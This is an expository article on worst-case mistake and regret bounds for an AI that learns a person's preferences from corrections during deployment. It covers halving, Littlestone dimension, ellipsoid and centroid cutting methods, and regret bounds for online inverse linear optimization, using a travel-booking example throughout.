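# Worst-case bounds on errors while an AI learns human preferences during deployment

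## What is being bounded: tasks, hidden preferences, mistakes and regret

An AI system that acts on a person's behalf usually starts work before it knows what that person wants. Its developers can train it on what people in general prefer, but it can learn a particular user's wishes, or what matters in an unfamiliar situation, only by acting and seeing how people react. Some errors are therefore unavoidable, but online learning, the branch of learning theory that deals with decisions made one after another, can bound them. Under stated assumptions, it is possible to prove an upper limit on the number of errors a learner will make, or on the total loss they cause, whatever cases it meets and in whatever order.

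Results of this kind go back to the 1980s. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) studied a learner that answers a series of yes/no questions and is told after each one whether it was right. He counted the wrong answers it would give in the worst case. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) applied this approach to human preferences, where an agent infers what a person values from corrections over many tasks.

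### The protocol

Suppose an assistant arranges travel for one person. Each trip is a task, a situation in which the assistant must choose from a set of available actions, here itineraries. The traveller weighs price, journey time and comfort in fixed proportions that the assistant does not know. The number of considerations is the dimension, *d*, which is 3 in this example. Each round runs as follows.

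1. A task arrives, with its list of itineraries and their features.
2. The assistant books one, or makes a mentor query: it asks a human to decide before it acts.
3. The traveller looks at the booking. If it falls short of the best available itinerary by more than a tolerance ε, the traveller corrects it, either with a demonstration (the itinerary they would have booked) or with a comparison (which of two itineraries is better).
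4. The assistant updates its candidate set, the collection of preference descriptions that still agree with all the feedback so far.

The loss is the shortfall in step 3, measured by the traveller's own preferences. Suppose the true weights are 0.2 for cheapness, 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for comfort, and there are three itineraries.

| Itinerary | Cheapness | Speed | Comfort | Value to the traveller |
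|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

C is the best itinerary. Booking B gives a loss of 0.01, and booking A gives a loss of 0.27. If θ* is the vector of true weights and *x* is the vector of an itinerary's features, the loss on task *t* is ℓₜ = θ* · (x_best − x_chosen). An assistant that assumed that price was almost all that mattered would book A. This is a realistic default, since according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without specific training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option.

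A mistake is a task on which the loss exceeds ε. With ε = 0.05, booking A is a mistake and booking B is not. A mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of mistakes that holds for every sequence of tasks the assumptions allow. Regret is the sum of the losses so far, R_T = ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T, where the horizon *T* is the number of tasks. Five trips with losses of 0.27, 0.01, 0, 0.12 and 0.01 give two mistakes and a regret of 0.41. Some regret bounds are horizon-free, meaning that they do not grow with *T*.

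Elsewhere in online learning, regret has a wider definition. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, measures it against any fixed decision the learner might have stuck to throughout. The travel assistant is a special case in which the learner recommends an action and then sees what the user would have chosen. If the traveller always chooses according to the same weights, the natural fixed decision for comparison is to use those weights on every trip. That decision always picks the best itinerary, so the two definitions agree.

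Mentor queries must be counted separately, because an assistant that asked about every trip would never do worse than its mentor but would save no work. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore require the number of queries to grow more slowly than *T*, so that the share of tasks on which the agent asks falls towards zero.

Amin and colleagues require the human reviewer only to signal whether the loss was too large, without calculating its size, and to show the preferred behaviour if it was. They argue that an action arguably should not count as a mistake if the person fails to notice that it was suboptimal. That is fair for a seat the traveller would not have minded, but much less convincing for a harm the traveller cannot see, such as an assistant passing passport details to a careless booking site.

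The guarantees also assume realizability, meaning that the person's true preferences are in the initial candidate set. For Amin and colleagues, this set can be as broad as every vector of *d* weights between −1 and 1. Even that set excludes a traveller who cares about something missing from the feature list, such as an airline's emissions, or one whose weights change from year to year.

### Why plan for the worst sequence of tasks

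The usual statistical guarantee for a machine-learning system assumes that the cases it meets in use are drawn independently from the same distribution as its training cases. Deployment breaks this assumption. For example, a travel assistant trained mostly on business trips may have to get a family to a funeral at short notice. The assistant's own behaviour also affects later requests, since a traveller who misses a tight connection it booked may start asking for different trips. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet novel scenarios in deployment, however careful the laboratory phase was.

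Worst-case analysis assumes no distribution over tasks. It supposes an adversarial task sequence, in which an imagined opponent picks each task to make the AI err as much as possible, possibly in response to what the AI has done so far. The analysis does not require real users to behave this way, because a bound that holds against such an opponent also holds for every other task sequence, including those the developers failed to foresee.

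A mistake bound covers every order in which an opponent might present the cases, so, as Littlestone pointed out, it does not show how early the mistakes will come. The opponent may repeat the same easy case for as long as it likes before presenting a hard one. Another long-standing criticism is that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) apply this criticism to a milder form of analysis, in which the data are random but come from the least favourable distribution. They note that real data are rarely worst-case and that learning in experiments can be much faster than such theory predicts. This is a good reason to prefer statistical estimates when a developer can sample the very tasks the system will face, but a developer releasing a system into new uses has no such sample. Plaut and colleagues also consider a compromise,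 the "smoothed" opponent, who chooses a distribution for each task rather than the task itself and may not put too much probability on any small region.

### Halving the candidates

The simplest mistake bound comes from counting. Suppose the assistant faces only yes/no questions (would this traveller accept this itinerary?) and starts with 1,024 candidate descriptions of the traveller, each of which implies an answer to every question. The halving algorithm gives the answer that most of the remaining candidates imply. If that answer is wrong, the algorithm eliminates every candidate that implied it, which is at least half of those remaining. So at most 512 candidates remain after one mistake, 256 after two, and one after ten. Realizability ensures that the true description is never eliminated, so if only one candidate is left, it is the true one. The assistant therefore makes at most ten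 mistakes, however many questions it answers.

The same argument gives at most log₂ *N* mistakes for *N* candidates. Littlestone noted that the proof still works if the learner updates only after mistakes. This suits the protocol above, where a satisfied traveller does nothing.

The bound changes slightly when there are more than two options. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred. The user's hidden weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price each take one of five values, which makes at most 5⁴ = 625 candidates. Leaving ties aside, at least a third of the candidates rank the most popular flight first. If the recommender always picks that flight, each mistake removes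 at least a third of the remaining candidates, so it can make at most 15 mistakes. Each user in the experiment stays for only five rounds, so a correct worst-case bound can be too loose to be useful in a short interaction.

### Littlestone dimension

Counting candidates can badly overstate the difficulty. Suppose the 1,024 candidates are all the combinations of ten independent likes and dislikes. An opponent can test one of these per trip and force all ten mistakes. If instead each candidate is a traveller who would accept only a different one of 1,024 itineraries, the majority answer is always "no". The first time that answer is wrong, the assistant learns which itinerary the traveller would accept, so it makes at most one mistake.

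What matters is how long an opponent can keep both answers open. A mistake tree lays this out. Each node is a question, each branch is an answer, and every path from top to bottom must agree with at least one candidate. Take a traveller who will pay up to some limit for a direct flight, where the limit is $50, $150, $250 or $350:

```
                Pay $200 more?
               /              \
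             yes               no
             /                   \
      Pay $300 more?         Pay $100 more?
        /       \              /       \
      yes        no          yes        no
      /           \          /           \
 limit $350  limit $250  limit $150  limit $50
```

The opponent starts at the top of the tree. At each question, it makes the assistant's answer wrong and follows the branch for the correct answer to the next question. The assistant makes two mistakes, and some candidate agrees with all the correct answers. The Littlestone dimension of a candidate set is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind, meaning one whose paths all have the same length. In this example, the dimension is 2.

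Littlestone proved that this number is the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can achieve in yes/no prediction. The opponent's walk down the tree shows that no such learner can do better. To match the bound, the learner computes the dimension of the candidates that would remain under each answer, and gives the answer with the larger dimension. The two dimensions cannot both equal the current dimension *k*, because joining their trees under the current question would make a tree of depth *k* + 1. So every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, and once it reaches zero the learner makes no more mistakes.

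The exact number can be surprising even for simple preferences. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, computed it for intervals, such as the hours between the earliest and latest times a traveller will depart. The obvious method is to wait for the first accepted departure, then search for each end of the interval separately. With seven departure slots, an opponent can force this method into five mistakes, while the optimum is four. Majority voting over the 29 possible intervals (counting the empty one) guarantees at most four, since log₂ 29 is a little under 5. The obvious method's worst case is one mistake above the optimum for 50,847 of the slot counts below 100,000, and never more than one above. Finding the dimension of an arbitrary list of candidates, however, is computationally hard.

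### A limit that can be any number

Suppose the traveller's limit for the direct flight can be any real number *c* between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars. The opponent first offers the upgrade at 0.5. If the assistant accepts, *c* turns out to be below 0.5, and the next offer is 0.25. If the assistant declines, *c* turns out to be above 0.5, and the next offer is 0.75. The opponent continues this way, so every answer is wrong and halves the remaining range. After *n* mistakes the range has width 2⁻ⁿ but still contains infinitely many possible limits, so the tree has infinite depth and no finite mistake bound exists.

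The same problem is easy when tasks are drawn independently at random. The difficulty of learning then depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of questions on which the candidates can produce every combination of answers. For thresholds it is 1, and the probability of error after *n* draws is of order 1/*n*. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) gives this gap between random and worst-case tasks as the main reason for studying opponents weaker than the worst case.

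A limit in whole dollars with no ceiling falls in between. The assistant can accept every offer until the first refusal. If that refusal comes at *x* dollars, only *x* limits are left (0 to *x* − 1), and halving makes at most log₂ *x* further mistakes. The number of mistakes is finite in every run, but nobody can bound it in advance because the opponent picks *x*. Bousquet and colleagues show that this weaker guarantee is available exactly when no single mistake tree is infinitely deep.

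### Three promises that are easy to confuse

Published guarantees differ in what they bound, and the word "regret" can make the difference easy to miss. Some guarantees mean that the average loss, R_T / *T*, goes to zero. Others mean that the total loss stays finite over any number of tasks. A mistake bound means that the number of mistakes is finite.

An assistant's average loss can approach zero while its total loss grows without limit. Suppose it makes a booking with the maximum loss of 1 on trips 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, and books perfectly otherwise. After 10,000 trips it has failed 100 times, for an average loss of 0.01. After a million trips it has failed 1,000 times, for an average loss of 0.001. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that even under an optimal regret bound, a learning system might give infinitely many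 patients the worst possible treatment. A vanishing average therefore offers no protection where a single error can be irreversible.

If any loss above zero counts as a mistake, the total loss can be finite even when the number of mistakes is unlimited. In the example of the traveller with a real-valued limit *c*, wrongly accepting an upgrade at price *x* loses the traveller *x* − *c*, and wrongly declining it loses *c* − *x*. Suppose the assistant always bets that *c* lies in the longer part of the remaining range. When it is wrong, *c* lies in the shorter part, so the loss is at most the length of that part, which is no more than the length just ruled out. Since the range began with length 1, all the losses together cannot exceed 1, yet the opponent can still force an error on every trip. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2018) describes a closely related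 problem in which the learner guesses a number and is told whether it was too high or too low. There too, binary search keeps the total error below a constant, even if it never guesses the hidden number exactly.

A positive tolerance closes this gap. If the total loss never exceeds *R*, fewer than *R*/ε tasks can have a loss above ε. For the upgrade offers with ε = 0.01 (ten dollars), that means fewer than 100 mistakes. Counting the mistakes directly lowers the bound to at most six, because each mistake at least halves the range, and once the range is no wider than 0.02, no answer can be wrong by more than 0.01.

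A bound on mistakes does not imply a bound on regret. Dann and colleagues observe that an algorithm can satisfy a bound on the number of errors larger than ε while losing more than ε/2 every time, and some algorithms do this because they stop learning once their errors are no larger than ε. With ε = 0.05, an assistant that loses 0.03 on each of a million trips has made no mistakes but has a regret of 30,000.

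## Counting corrections: narrowing the set of possible preferences after each mistake

The halving algorithm counts candidates, so it gives no bound when preferences are real-valued weights, because there are infinitely many candidates. A proof can instead track the volume of the candidate set. If every mistake removes at least a fixed share of that volume, and the tolerance ε guarantees that a small region around the true weights always remains, the mistakes must eventually stop. Amin and colleagues proved their 2017 mistake bound this way.

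Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from a person's behaviour. Its weakness is that behaviour in a single task always fits infinitely many reward functions. Someone who takes the same train every morning may care about the fare, the journey time or the chance of a seat. An AI that guesses the wrong reason can copy the commute perfectly and still plan a bad holiday for that person. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning addresses this by following one person through many tasks.

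### A known goal and a hidden remainder

In each task, the person wants to maximise the sum of two rewards, θ* + R. The AI knows R, the goal of the current task, but not θ*, which covers the person's general preferences and safety concerns and stays the same across tasks. In Amin and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, R might reward the car for parallel parking, while θ* covers good driving in general, such as courtesy to pedestrians and other vehicles. A car that maximised R alone could park successfully but block in the cars next to it. In the travel example, R was zero and θ* held all the traveller's weights.

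Parking takes many steps, so the AI chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in every state. Amin and colleagues represent each policy by a vector *x* that records how much of the time the car spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is (θ* + R) · *x*, the same kind of weighted sum as the value of an itinerary. The mistake bound depends only on the dimension *d* and the tolerance, not on the number of possible policies, which may be enormous.

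The loss is now (θ* + R) · (x_best − x_chosen). The mistake bound assumes that every hidden weight lies between −1 and 1, and that the absolute values of each action's features add up to at most 1.

### The ellipsoid algorithm

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in *d* dimensions, that always contains the true weights.

1. It starts with the cube of all weight vectors whose entries lie between −1 and 1, and encloses the cube in the smallest possible ellipsoid, a ball of radius √*d*.
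2. When a task arrives, it takes the centre *c* of the current ellipsoid as its estimate and chooses the action that maximises (*c* + R) · *x*.
3. If the loss is at most ε, the person says nothing and the ellipsoid stays the same.
4. If the loss exceeds ε, the person demonstrates the best action. Writing *v* for x_best − x_chosen, the learner discards every candidate θ with (θ − *c*) · *v* < 0. This removes exactly half of the ellipsoid.
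5. It encloses the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, and continues with that.

This learner is proper, meaning that it fixes a single estimate of the preferences before it sees the task and then acts optimally for that estimate. Its first estimate sets every weight to zero, so at first it pursues only the stated goal, and the car parks well but ignores its neighbours.

The table of itineraries in the previous section can be used to illustrate a cut. Suppose the assistant estimates the traveller's weights as 0.8 for cheapness and 0.1 each for speed and comfort. Itinerary A scores 0.78 and C scores 0.55, so the assistant books A. The traveller, whose true weights make C better by 0.27, demonstrates C. The assistant then keeps only the candidate weights for which C's score minus A's is at least −0.23, the difference under its old estimate.

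The demonstration also implies that C beats B, but the true margin between them is only 0.01. A cut based on that comparison could pass very close to the true weights and remove part of the region that must remain for the proof to hold. The algorithm therefore compares the demonstrated action only with the action it chose.

### Why the mistakes must stop

A mistake means that (θ* + R) · *v* > ε. The AI chose its action because no other scored higher under its own estimate, so (*c* + R) · *v* ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first eliminates R and leaves

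(θ* − *c*) · *v* > ε.

So θ* lies in the half that the algorithm keeps. The boundary of the cut passes through *c* because the AI acted on *c* and the cut keeps the candidates that differ from *c* in the direction of the correction.

The cuts also never remove any candidate in a small box around θ*, where every weight is within ε/2 of its true value. Any discarded candidate θ satisfies (θ − *c*) · *v* < 0, and subtracting this from the inequality above gives (θ* − θ) · *v* > ε. The absolute values of the entries of *v* add up to at most 2, since *v* is the difference between two feature vectors whose entries each add up to at most 1. The product can therefore exceed ε only if θ and θ* differ by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. If some true weights are at an extreme, such as exactly 1, part of the box lies outside the original cube, but a box with sides of ε/2 always remains inside.

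The last quantity needed is the volume that each cut removes. A cut halves the ellipsoid, but the new ellipsoid drawn around the remaining half is much larger than that half. *Convex Optimization* (2014), a monograph on optimisation algorithms, derives its exact shape. When the old ellipsoid is a ball, the new one is *d*/(*d* + 1) times as wide in the direction of the cut and *d*/√(*d*² − 1) times as wide in every other direction. In ten dimensions these factors are 0.909 and 1.005, so the new ellipsoid has 95.1% of the old one's volume. Amin and colleagues use a simpler general formula, under which the new volume is at most e^(−1/(2(*d* + 1))) times the old. For *d* = 10, this bound is 95.6%.

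The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √*d*, and it can never become smaller in volume than a ball of radius ε/4, which fits inside the protected box. The logarithm of the volume can therefore fall by at most *d* · ln(4√*d*/ε) in total. Each mistake lowers it by at least 1/(2(*d* + 1)), so

number of mistakes ≤ 2*d*(*d* + 1) · ln(4√*d*/ε).

With *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 220 × ln(126.5), or about 1,065 mistakes. The bound is horizon-free.

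The tolerance is less strict than it may seem, because it applies on the assumed scale. If each of ten features runs from 0 to 1, the developer has to divide them all by ten to satisfy the assumption, so a shortfall of 0.1 on the original scale becomes 0.01. The bound for that shortfall rises to about 1,571.

The learner has more to estimate when preferences depend on circumstances. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) extended the algorithm to medical treatment, where the right goals for a patient depend on characteristics such as age and weight. With *d* such characteristics and *k* features of the patient's condition, the learner must estimate *dk* numbers. The mistake bound grows roughly with the square of *dk*, and it holds even if an opponent chooses the order of the patients.

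### Cutting through the centroid

An ellipsoid is easy to store and update, but it loses most of the information in each correction. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, point out that drawing a new ellipsoid around the remaining half adds back most of the volume just removed, so removing a constant fraction of the volume takes about *d* cuts.

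The alternative is to keep the exact candidate set, which is the original cube minus everything the cuts have removed, and to act on its centroid, the average of all the points in it. Levin and Newman independently discovered this method in 1965, and in optimisation it is called the centre-of-gravity method. It relies on Grünbaum's 1960 proof that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume (about 37%) on each side. A cone comes closest to this limit because its centroid lies near the base, so a cut parallel to the base leaves a long tip with relatively little volume.

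A short derivation, which does not appear in Amin and colleagues' paper, gives the resulting mistake bound. The argument about θ* and the box around it never used the fact that *c* was the centre of an ellipsoid, so it also holds when *c* is the centroid. The candidate set starts with volume 2^*d*, the volume of the cube, and always contains a box of volume (ε/2)^*d*. The logarithm of the volume can therefore fall by at most *d* · ln(4/ε). Each mistake leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, which lowers the logarithm by at least 0.459. Hence

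number of mistakes ≤ *d* · ln(4/ε) / 0.459 ≈ 2.2 · *d* · ln(4/ε).

For *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 80.

| | *d* = 10, ε = 0.1 | *d* = 10, ε = 0.01 | *d* = 20, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid centre | 1,065 | 1,571 | 4,357 |
| Centroid | 80 | 131 | 161 |

Doubling the number of considerations roughly quadruples the ellipsoid bound but only doubles the centroid bound. The centroid bound matches, up to a constant factor, the lower bound of order *d* · log(1/ε) that Amin and colleagues proved (explained below in "Errors that no learner can avoid").

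*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar bound for a route planner that recommends a route and then sees which one the user takes. The planner sees the user's choice even when its recommendation was almost as good, so some cuts can pass arbitrarily close to the true weights. The paper therefore pads the candidate set with a layer of thickness 1/*T* to keep the volume from vanishing, and uses the centroid of the padded set. Each round with a loss above roughly 50*d*/*T* removes at least a tenth of the padded volume, so there are at most order *d* · log *T* such rounds. Replacing 1/*T* with a thickness proportional to ε/*d* turns this into a bound of order *d* · log(*d*/ε) on the number of mistakes. This agrees with the derivation except for the extra *d* inside the logarithm, which comes from the padding.

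The person's silence on small losses serves the same purpose as the padding, and the argument needs both. Lobel and colleagues study the earlier number-guessing problem with several hidden weights, where the learner never finds out whether its error exceeded ε. They prove that plain centroid cutting can make on the order of *d*² · log(1/(ε√*d*)) mistakes in this setting. The candidate set can shrink to almost no volume yet stay long in some direction, and the opponent can keep asking about that direction.

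#### The cost of computing a centroid

Rademacher (2007) proved in *Approximating the Centroid is Hard* that computing the exact centroid of a set defined by flat cuts is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The practical solution is to sample points from the set by a random walk and average them. According to *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026), cuts through this approximate centroid still remove a constant fraction of the volume with high probability, and computing the exact centroid takes little computation in up to three dimensions.

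A lemma in Rademacher's paper lets us calculate how much approximating the centroid raises the mistake bound. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidate set in its narrowest direction. If the estimate is within 0.1σ of the true centroid, each cut leaves at most 73% of the volume instead of 63%, which raises the bound in the running example from 80 mistakes to 118. This is still a ninth of the ellipsoid bound.

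*Lectures on optimization* (2026) describes the centre-of-gravity method as impractical in its basic form, although it needs the fewest possible queries. According to *Convex Optimization*, people almost never use the ellipsoid method, mainly because the ellipsoid's volume shrinks at close to the guaranteed worst-case rate even on easy problems. Vaidya's compromise needs on the order of *d* · log *d* cuts for a fixed accuracy, with no more computation than the ellipsoid method. When each cut takes a person's time and follows a real error, avoiding hundreds of mistakes can easily justify the extra computing.

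### When the person sees only one attempt

So far, the person has judged whole policies by their average results and demonstrated complete optimal behaviour. In practice, a passenger watches the car park itself once. That attempt may go well or badly by luck, so the passenger cannot tell from it whether the policy was good. Amin and colleagues therefore let the person judge individual actions. An action counts as a mistake if taking it and then behaving optimally would be more than ε worse than behaving optimally from the start.

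The person then demonstrates from the state where the mistake occurred. A demonstration from the start of the task might never reach that state and so might teach the AI nothing about it. It could also earn less reward than the AI's own attempt, since the AI may have been lucky before the mistake.

One demonstration is a noisy sample of what the person would do on average, and a cut based on it could remove the true weights. The algorithm therefore collects a batch of mistakes, averages the corrections and then makes one cut. The error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so distinguishing losses of size ε takes a batch whose size is proportional to 1/ε². The bound becomes of order *d*²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and holds with high probability instead of certainty.

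Making the tolerance ten times smaller now multiplies the bound by at least a hundred, whereas before it added 507 mistakes to the ellipsoid bound in ten dimensions. The constants are also very large. For *d* = 10, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the inequality used in the proof requires about 300,000 demonstrations per cut. The theorem states a much smaller batch size, but that size does not satisfy the inequality. The result shows that the number of mistakes is finite and how it scales, but it does not give developers a number they could use for planning.

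Belogolovsky and colleagues found the same 1/ε² dependence in their version. They also compared the ellipsoid method with gradient methods, which adjust the estimate a little after each demonstration. The ellipsoid method needs far fewer demonstrations as ε shrinks if the expert can supply exact average behaviour, an assumption they call unrealistic. With sampled demonstrations that advantage disappears, and the gradient methods handle many dimensions better. Some gradient methods, unlike the ellipsoid method, also work with deep neural networks. The mistake bounds in this section apply to a weighted sum of known features, not directly to a network that learns its own features.

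### When the AI chooses the tasks

An AI that can choose its own tasks needs far fewer demonstrations. Amin and colleagues construct a task with a reference state whose reward is zero. In every other state, the person can either stay or move to the reference state. The AI sets the known reward R for each state. If the person would stay in state *s*, then θ*(*s*) + R(*s*) is at least zero, and if the person would leave, it is at most zero. Each demonstration shows whether the person would stay or leave for every state at once. By adjusting R after each demonstration, the AI runs a binary search on all the weights in parallel, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the dimension.

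Each weight starts in an interval of length 2, which shrinks to length 1/16 after five demonstrations. If the AI uses the midpoint of each interval as its estimate, every estimate is within 1/32 of the true weight, so the loss on any later task is at most 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06. Five demonstrations therefore guarantee a loss below 0.1, compared with a bound of 80 mistakes when an opponent chooses the tasks.

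Part of the difference comes from what counts as one demonstration. With ten hidden weights, five demonstrations contain 50 yes/no answers, so the person's effort still grows with the number of considerations. The rest comes from letting the AI choose the questions. An assistant could use this approach when a new user signs up, by asking about a set of invented trips. Once real requests arrive, the user chooses the tasks, and the worst-case bounds apply again.

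### When the AI has identified the weights

An AI can make few mistakes without knowing θ*. For example, if a traveller books the same trip every week, then after one correction the assistant can keep copying the demonstrated booking without learning what the traveller would want on any other trip.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every state leaves the best policy unchanged in every task, because it changes every policy's value by the same amount. Amin and colleagues show that any other difference between reward functions changes the best policy in at least one possible task. They remove the remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one reference state at zero, which leaves a single true θ* to find.

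Their Proposition 2 shows that if no possible task could make the AI err again, however it breaks ties, then its estimate *c* is within ε of θ* in every weight. To see why, suppose one weight in *c* is off by more than ε. An opponent can set R = −*c*, so that the AI values every action at zero, and then offer a choice between an action with no features and one that has only the misjudged feature. The AI sees a tie, but the true values differ by more than ε, so it may pick the wrong action. Conversely, if *c* is within ε/2 of every true weight, the AI can make no further mistakes, because no loss can exceed ε.

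The condition covers every possible task, so the AI cannot verify it from its record of past tasks. A thousand trips without a correction could mean that the AI knows the traveller's weights exactly, or only that the trips were too similar to reveal its remaining errors. This matters for any plan to end supervision once the AI has learned the preferences (see "When a record of errors justifies less oversight").

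Amin and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, where the available actions are fixed but the AI can choose the known reward R. What the AI can learn then depends on how much the actions differ. For example, if every itinerary costs the same, no choice of R can reveal how much the traveller cares about price. Their score, spread(X), measures how much the *K* available actions vary in the direction of least variation. If the score is positive, some sequence of about *d*² · log(*d*/ε) tasks brings every estimated weight to within ε · √((*K* − 1)/2) / spread(X) of its true value.

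The theorem shows that a suitable sequence exists, but it does not give the AI a way to follow it. The proof again sets R = −*c* so that all the actions tie, then assumes that the AI breaks the tie by picking the worst one, which produces the most informative correction. The AI can set R, but it does not know which action is worst.

### Losses below the tolerance

As the previous section showed, losses below the tolerance can add up without counting as mistakes. Against the ellipsoid and centroid methods, an opponent can push the total of these losses close to ε*T*. Suppose the first task offers two actions, and the stated goal R slightly favours the one the person likes less. The AI picks that action, which has a true loss of 0.099. Because this is below the tolerance ε = 0.1, the person says nothing and the AI's estimate does not change, so the opponent can repeat the task indefinitely.

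One response is to make ε smaller. With the centroid method, no single loss can exceed 4, because the estimate and the true weights both lie in the original cube. The regret is therefore at most ε*T* plus 4 times the mistake bound. Choosing ε = 1/*T* reduces ε*T* to 1 and makes the total of order *d* · log *T*, the same rate that Gollapudi and colleagues prove. For ten considerations and a million tasks, the regret is at most about 1,330. But the person must now notice and correct a shortfall of one millionth. The mistake bound grows slowly as ε shrinks, but the attention required of the person quickly becomes unrealistic.

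If close calls never occur, the tolerance can be zero. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, counts every suboptimal action as a mistake and assumes that under some weight vector, not necessarily the true one, the right action beats every alternative by a margin of at least γ in every task. The earlier proof still works with that vector in place of θ* and γ in place of ε, so the centroid method would make at most about 2.2 · *d* · ln(4/γ) mistakes of any size, provided that the person corrects all of them. Kitaoka obtains finite bounds without computing centroids by using standard online learning algorithms that change their estimates only after a mistake. One of them needs on the order of *d*² operations per mistake, plus a step that moves the estimate back into the allowed range.

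Margins arise naturally when choices involve whole units, such as seats or vehicles. If the quantities are bounded, two actions can differ in only finitely many ways, so an opponent cannot keep constructing choices that are closer and closer to a tie. Prices and times that can take any value do not guarantee a margin, as the traveller with a real-valued spending limit showed. Limiting the total loss then requires learning from small errors too, so work on regret, such as *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026), assumes that after every task the AI sees an action chosen by the person.

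## Bounding the total loss over an unlimited number of tasks

An AI can learn even from small errors if, after every task, it sees which action the person would have chosen, such as the itinerary a traveller books. Learning this way is called online inverse linear optimization or contextual recommendation. The first regret bound, from 2017, grew with the square root of the number of tasks. By October 2026, researchers had a small bound that does not grow with the number of tasks, so it limits the total loss over any period.

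The AI sees the person's choice but never learns how much worse its own recommendation was. Most of the bounds assume that θ* and every action lie in the unit ball, meaning that the squares of each vector's entries add up to at most 1, so the loss on one task is at most 2. The bounds hold for any sequence of tasks, even one chosen by an adversary.

Gollapudi and colleagues point out that regret in this setting is what a user would lose by following every recommendation blindly. Travellers who make their own bookings lose nothing, and their bookings provide the feedback. If the assistant books without asking, someone must still tell it afterwards which itinerary was best, even if the one it booked was almost as good.

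### Turning recommendations into a guessing game

Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the problem to a simpler one, the cutting-plane game. A point θ* is hidden in a ball of radius ρ. In each round the learner chooses a point *p*. The opponent sees *p* and replies with a unit vector *u* such that (θ* − *p*) · *u* ≥ 0, so θ* lies on the side of *p* that *u* points to. The learner's loss is *r* = (θ* − *p*) · *u*, the distance from θ* to the hyperplane through *p* perpendicular to *u*. The learner sees *u* but not *r*.

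Any method for this game can also make recommendations. The AI uses *p* as its estimate of the weights and recommends the action that scores highest under *p*. Let δ be x_best − x_chosen and |δ| its length. If the person chooses a different action, the AI sets *u* = δ/|δ| and treats the task as one round of the game. As in the proof for the ellipsoid method, *p* · δ ≤ 0 because the AI's action was optimal for *p*, while θ* · δ ≥ 0 because the person's action was optimal for θ*. Together these make *u* a legal reply, and they also give

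loss = θ* · δ ≤ (θ* − *p*) · δ = |δ| *r* ≤ 2*r*.

The total loss is therefore at most twice the total paid in the game. If each task also has a known goal R, as in the parking example, the same bound holds because R cancels out of the difference. The argument requires only that the person's choice is at least as good as the AI's (see "Noisy, mistaken, manipulated and changing human feedback").

Classical cutting-plane methods, such as the ellipsoid method, are designed to make one cut pass close to the hidden point after few rounds. Their guarantees do not rule out large losses from later cuts, so bounding the total loss requires a different analysis.

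### Bounds that grow with the number of tasks

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider obtained the 2017 bound with standard online learning methods. One such method is gradient descent, which moves the estimate a fixed distance η in the direction *u* after each correction. This changes the squared distance between *p* and θ* by −2η*r* + η². The squared distance starts at no more than ρ² and cannot become negative, so after *T* rounds

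2η · (*r*₁ + … + *r*_T) ≤ ρ² + η²*T*.

Choosing η = ρ/√*T* limits the total cost in the game to ρ√*T*. On the unit ball, the assistant's total loss is then at most 2√*T*, or 2,000 over a million tasks.

The bound depends on the horizon through the term η², which is added for every correction, even in a direction the learner has already explored many times. Much of the later progress came from reducing this term in familiar directions.

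In 2021 Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel proved a bound of order *d*⁴ · log *T*. Their method keeps a region of possible weights and uses its circumcentre, the centre of the smallest ball enclosing it. Gollapudi and colleagues lowered the bound to order *d* · log *T* with their padded centroid method. Both methods must store constraints from all past corrections, so each task takes longer to process than the one before. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate that the centroid method needs at least on the order of *d*⁵*T*³ operations per task. With ten considerations and a thousand tasks, that is about 10¹⁴ operations.

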